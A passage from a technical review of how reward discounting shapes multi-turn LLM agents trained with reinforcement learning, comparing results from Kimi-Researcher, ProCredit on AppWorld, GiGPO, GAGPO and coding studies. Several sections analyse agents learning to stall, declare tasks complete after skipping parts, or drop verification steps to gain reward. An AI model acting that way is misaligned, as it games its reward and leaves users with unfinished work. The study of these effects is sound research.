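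The agent did better when Liu and colleagues kept the reward for wrong answers at 0 and normalized the returns over the batch. Every turn of a failed attempt then gets the same negative advantage, however long the attempt lasts, so the agent no longer benefits from stalling.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has also used a discount. Its *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a web research agent that, on average, takes 23 steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. The company trained the agent mainly with REINFORCE. In a correct attempt of T steps, step i receives the final reward multiplied by γ^(T−i), the same formula that Chen and colleagues use. The company's stated aim is to help the model discover shorter and more efficient ways to explore.

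Moonshot AI applies this decay only to correct attempts. It doesn't specify in its description whether wrong answers receive a negative reward. If they do, that reward stays the same size however late the answer comes, so the agent would gain nothing by postponing a wrong answer.

Training raised the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.6% to 26.9%, but Moonshot AI reports neither the value of γ nor a training run without discounting. The value matters a great deal at this length, because the first step of a successful 23-step episode would receive 90% of the reward at γ = 0.995, 32% at 0.95 and 10% at 0.9.

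The company also tested letting the agent discard documents it no longer needed. The version trained with this ability took 30% more steps and performed better, because it could gather more information. The developers thus discouraged unnecessary steps while making room for useful ones, and too strong a discount would have discouraged the useful ones too.

### Stronger effects on other multi-turn tasks

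No published study appears to compare a web research agent across a range of discount factors. The closest evidence is *Learning to Explore* (2026), which trained agents in text-based environments and on graphical user interfaces, with γ from 0.5 to 1. The average number of steps grew with γ in every environment. The numbers for the household tasks in ALFWorld were as follows.

| Discount factor γ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
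|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 12.4 | 14.8 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 43.9 |

The undiscounted agent took almost twice as many steps as the one trained at γ = 0.9. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 cut the number of steps by more than a quarter. The researchers chose 0.9 for all environments as the best compromise between speed and performance. They warn that with γ near 1, an agent may collect so much redundant information that it makes worse decisions.

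This effect is far larger than the 5.7% in web research, but the discount was also far stronger. At γ = 0.9, ten extra steps cut the reward by 65%, compared with 5% at γ = 0.995. The training method in *Learning to Explore* is also designed to encourage exploration, so an undiscounted agent rewarded only for success might explore less.

The best γ on ALFWorld also depends on the method. *Back to the Definition*, described earlier, reports its highest scores on that benchmark at γ = 0.97 and 0.99. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which applies discounted turn-level returns to models that use tools while they reason, calls the right choice of γ crucial to successful training.

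Shorter attempts are not always better. *ProCredit* also found that agents used fewer turns at γ = 0.95, but they completed fewer of its tool-use tasks than at γ = 1.

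## When discounting lowers success on long tool-use tasks

The strongest evidence against discounting comes from tasks where an agent has to get several things right before it stops. *ProCredit* compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 on such tasks, taken from the AppWorld collection of simulated apps, and found that discounting lowered success more for larger models.

### The AppWorld comparison

One AppWorld task asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off the other alarms. A test program checks the new time and whether the alarms labeled Gym and Work are off. The attempt ends when the agent declares the task complete or reaches the 50-turn limit, and it succeeds only if every check passes.

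During training, *ProCredit* runs these checks after every turn and rewards progress. If Φₜ is the share of checks passed after turn t, that turn earns

rₜ = 0.5·(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

and a successful attempt earns a further 1 at the end. A turn that only reads information earns nothing, and a turn that undoes earlier work loses reward. The discount applies to the turn-level returns calculated from these rewards. Each turn's advantage also includes the undiscounted comparison between whole attempts described earlier.

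The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 others. They trained each version three times. The table gives the average share of tasks completed and the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Model size | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProCredit* | 4 billion | 68.5% ± 2.5 | 71.5% ± 0.5 |
| | 9 billion | 68.2% ± 5.7 | 78.2% ± 2.6 |
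| | 35 billion | 65.1% ± 7.4 | 78.7% ± 0.9 |
| GiGPO | 4 billion | 64.5% ± 3.8 | 64.7% ± 5.1 |
| | 9 billion | 69.8% ± 2.2 | 75.3% ± 2.0 |
| | 35 billion | 57.0% ± 3.3 | 74.4% ± 5.2 |

With only three runs per version, the 3-point difference for the smallest model could be due to chance, and the smallest model's success rate hardly changed with GiGPO. The differences for the larger models are harder to attribute to chance, because they are large and appear with both methods. Models trained with ordinary GRPO, with no discount and no progress rewards, completed 66.3%, 72.8% and 75.0% of the tasks at the three sizes. At the two larger sizes, discounting therefore lowered the success rate by more than the progress rewards raised it.

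### Why the shortest success gets the most credit

According to the proposed explanation, each added turn that changes nothing in the apps delays every later reward by one turn. At γ = 0.95, earlier turns then lose 5% of the credit they would have received for those rewards, and ten such added turns remove about 40% of it. The reduction is the same whether the agent reread a page for no reason or looked up something it needed.

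The effect is easiest to see when all eight attempts at a task succeed, because then only the turn-level returns can give one attempt more credit than another. The researchers collected these groups from the discounted training runs and averaged the credit within each attempt. The shortest attempt had the highest average in 92% to 94% of the groups, depending on the model. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened in only 5% to 16% of the groups.

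This incentive made the discounted agents' attempts shorter than those of GRPO agents, by 9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 9-billion-parameter one. The undiscounted agents' attempts were about as long as GRPO's. The researchers also grouped the test tasks by difficulty, measured by how often GRPO agents completed them.

| Model size and task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
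|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

*ProCredit* concludes that discounting removed steps that the medium and hard tasks required, while the easy tasks had few turns to remove. The results only partly fit this explanation. On easy tasks, the smaller model cut its turns by 16%, about the same proportion as on medium tasks, but its success rate fell by less than one percentage point, so most of those turns must have been unnecessary. The larger model cut its turns on easy tasks by a similar proportion, and its success rate fell by 6.6 points.

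A discount is also meant to trade some accuracy for speed, so a lower success rate does not by itself mean that training went wrong. A rough test is to multiply each success rate by 0.95 once for every turn after the first, using the average number of turns. By this measure, the smaller model improved at all three difficulty levels. The larger model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.45 on easy tasks, stayed at 0.27 on medium tasks and fell from 0.041 to 0.030 on hard ones.

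Much of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect the tradeoff between accuracy and speed set by γ = 0.95. On medium tasks, the larger model completed nearly 14 percentage points fewer tasks, but its discounted score was about the same as before. The discounted score clearly fell only on hard tasks. The calculation is approximate because the average number of turns includes failed attempts and the training also used progress rewards and undiscounted scores.

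### Discounting only some groups

If the preference for the shortest success caused the whole drop in success, discounting only the groups where every attempt succeeds should produce the same drop. The researchers tested this, along with a version that discounts the other groups and gives no turn-level credit in groups where every attempt succeeds.

| Where the discount applies | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
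|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Only groups where all attempts succeed | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| All groups | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| Only groups with a failure; no turn-level credit in the rest | 69.8% | 68.9% | 71.5% |

Applying the discount only to groups in which every attempt succeeded lowered success by 4 to 5 points for the two larger models and did not change it for the smallest. Extending the discount to groups with at least one failed attempt lowered success by another 3, 5 and 9 points, in order of model size, so these groups accounted for more than half of the loss.

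In those groups, discounting can give the early turns of a failed attempt a higher return than those of a successful one. Suppose an agent takes 40 turns to complete a task and passes all the checks at the end. At γ = 0.95, the return from its first turn is only 0.20. Another attempt passes two thirds of the checks on turn 5 and then fails, and its first-turn return is 0.27. Without a discount, the returns would be 1.5 and 0.33. The comparison between whole attempts is undiscounted and still favors the success, but the turn-level returns favor the opening of the failed attempt. This could encourage an agent to make the obvious changes quickly and stop, although the researchers did not test whether it does.

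### Whether the lost turns were necessary

A careful agent would read the list of alarms before changing it and might read it again afterward to check that the changes worked. Neither reading earns a progress reward. In a five-turn solution to the alarm task, the agent reads the list, makes three changes and declares the task complete. At γ = 1, the return is 1.5 whether it is measured from the reading turn or from the first change. At γ = 0.95, it is 1.27 from the reading turn and 1.33 from the first change. An agent that could make the changes without reading the list would start with a return of 1.33. Reading first is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by more than about 5%.

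This shows how discounting could lead an agent to skip reading and checking, but *ProCredit* does not report which kinds of turns disappeared. The discounted agents may also have combined several tool calls into one turn or made fewer failed calls. On hard tasks, at least four in five attempts failed, so the average length comes mostly from failed attempts. The drop from 31 to 24 turns could partly reflect the agent giving up sooner on tasks it would have failed anyway. Counting reading, changing and checking turns separately for successes and failures would help to distinguish these explanations.

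Unstable training may also have contributed to the drop in success. The discounted *ProCredit* runs varied much more than the undiscounted ones, especially for the largest model. Discounted returns partly reflect a turn's position in the attempt, which adds noise. But GiGPO's runs did not become more variable with the discount, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### Milder discounts, progress rewards and centering

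The researchers tried only γ = 1 and γ = 0.95, which was GiGPO's default. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced GiGPO, used 0.95 for household tasks with a limit of 50 steps and online shopping tasks with a limit of 15. This is a strong discount on AppWorld, where the undiscounted agents often took 20 to 30 turns. The first turn of a 30-turn success would receive 23% of a final reward at γ = 0.95, but 86% at γ = 0.995. The AppWorld result is therefore evidence against 0.95, but provides little evidence about the milder discount that Chen and colleagues used for web research.

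All the discounted AppWorld runs also used progress rewards, which could lessen or worsen the harm from discounting. They give the agent part of its reward earlier, so discounting reduces that part less. But they also reward partial solutions, and the discount makes quick partial solutions more attractive. A run with γ = 0.95 and no progress rewards would show which effect is larger.

The way the program centers the returns does not seem to be the only reason discounting lowers success. *ProCredit* compares each turn with all turns at the same task, while this version of GiGPO compares it only with turns at which the agent had passed the same checks. Both methods did worse with a discount at the two larger sizes. But GiGPO's narrower groups still mix different situations, because a turn spent reading a list and the turn that then changes it can fall into the same group. Neither method uses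 the whole-batch normalization of Liu and colleagues, so the comparison does not show how their algorithm would perform on AppWorld.

### Tasks where faster attempts are also more reliable

The number-guessing game gave the opposite result because its fastest strategy, halving the range, is also its most reliable. The agent also can't stop too early, since only a correct guess ends the game before the turn limit. An AppWorld agent, however, can declare a task complete after skipping part of it.

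The number-guessing agent also had much less delay to deal with, because halving takes at most six turns.

*GAGPO* (2026) found a large benefit from discounting on ALFWorld's text-based household tasks. Like GiGPO, its method compares turns that start from the same state, but it estimates how good each state is from the attempts that passed through it. The agent was a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose main reward came at the end of the task.

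| γ | λ | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 90.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 92.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 93.5% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 91.7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 82.7% |

At λ = 0.8, removing the discount lowered success by almost 11 points. *GAGPO* attributes this to noise that builds up when credit is passed back over many turns. But how far credit is passed back can't be the whole explanation, because the run with γ = 0.95 and λ = 1 completed 91.7% of the tasks even though it carries later errors back further than the run with γ = 1 and λ = 0.8. The weight on those errors shrinks by 5% per turn in the first run and by 20% in the second.

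The discount may have helped by discouraging wandering. On ALFWorld, an unsuccessful attempt continues until it reaches the step limit, so an agent that wastes fewer steps is less likely to fail. At γ = 1, revisiting a location does not reduce the agent's return if it still finishes in time. At γ = 0.95, states closer to the goal have higher values, which gives the agent a reason to head toward it.

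The results in *Back to the Definition* partly fit this distinction between tasks. Raising γ helped more on WebShop than on ALFWorld. A WebShop agent ends the attempt by buying a product, so it can buy too soon. But ALFWorld scores were already near the maximum, which left less room for improvement. The method needs γ below 1 to guarantee that its state values converge, which may be why the researchers did not test γ = 1.

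*Turn-PPO* also varied γ on WebShop and recommends 0.99 per turn as relatively stable and close to the best. With token-level PPO, γ had to stay at 1.

### Small or indirect effects in mathematics and coding

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* tested four values of γ on mathematics problems, giving the model at most three turns to solve each one with code. Average accuracy on two tests was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1. These differences are small, which is unsurprising with so few turns.

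The runs at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 may also differ in whether they used the partial rewards that the method normally gives to wrong answers. The scores at γ = 1 are identical to those of a run without partial rewards. In a comparison where neither run had partial rewards, adding the discount lowered average accuracy from 46.2% to 45.3%. The experiment therefore gives little support to its conclusion that γ = 0.9 is better than no discount.

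In some coding tasks, γ does not affect the incentive to finish early. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics processors and improve them over a fixed number of turns. Each version received a score for correctness and running speed, and a turn's return was the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones. With scores summed this way, γ = 0.4 worked better over eight turns than γ = 0.8. Because the agent couldn't stop early, γ only determined how much credit a flawed early version received for better versions that followed.

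### Evidence on skipped verification

No published experiment appears to show directly that a speed incentive made an agent skip checks it needed, but some studies show what can happen when an agent checks too little or too much.

*Learning What to Skip* (2026) studied a system in which several language-model agents write code and another verifies it. On one set of 100 short programming problems, removing the verifier raised the share solved from 69% to 70% and reduced the number of tokens by about 16%. On another set of 100, it lowered the share from 63% to 61%. In the two problems lost, both coding agents had made the same mistake, which the verifier would have repaired. Most problems did not need verification, but a few did. The researchers removed the verifier themselves, so the experiment measured the effect of skipping verification but did not test whether a discount would teach an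 agent to skip it.

Agents can also check for too long. *SWE-Master* (2026), on training agents to fix software, reports that early in reinforcement learning the model sometimes kept writing and changing tests instead of submitting its work. About 24% of the attempts that were cut off before submission had already solved the problem. The researchers then submitted the current version automatically when an agent ran out of time or turns, and adjusted the reward according to how the attempt ended. In such cases an incentive to finish could raise the success rate, if the agent can tell when its work is done.

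*SWE-MILE* (2026) gave agents credit for reaching milestones in a repair. Over training, their success rate on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, generally rose while the number of turns fell. Agents rewarded only for the outcome also improved, but they used more and more turns. Some of the added turns were probably unnecessary, although the comparison doesn't show how many were checks.

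*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) trained search agents on factual questions and varied a penalty on the number of searches. A penalty weight of 0.1 made training more stable and answers more accurate than no penalty, while a weight of 0.3 lowered accuracy. This could be because a weak penalty removes mostly redundant searches and a strong one also removes useful ones, but the study did not classify the searches.

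An agent can also save turns without skipping checks. In one example from the mathematics experiments with code, a model trained at γ = 0.9 built its test into the program that searched for the answer. The GRPO model counted first and tested afterward, and its test failed. The two models differed in more than the discount, so the example doesn't show that γ caused the better check. But a test within the same step adds no turn, so a per-turn discount doesn't penalize it.
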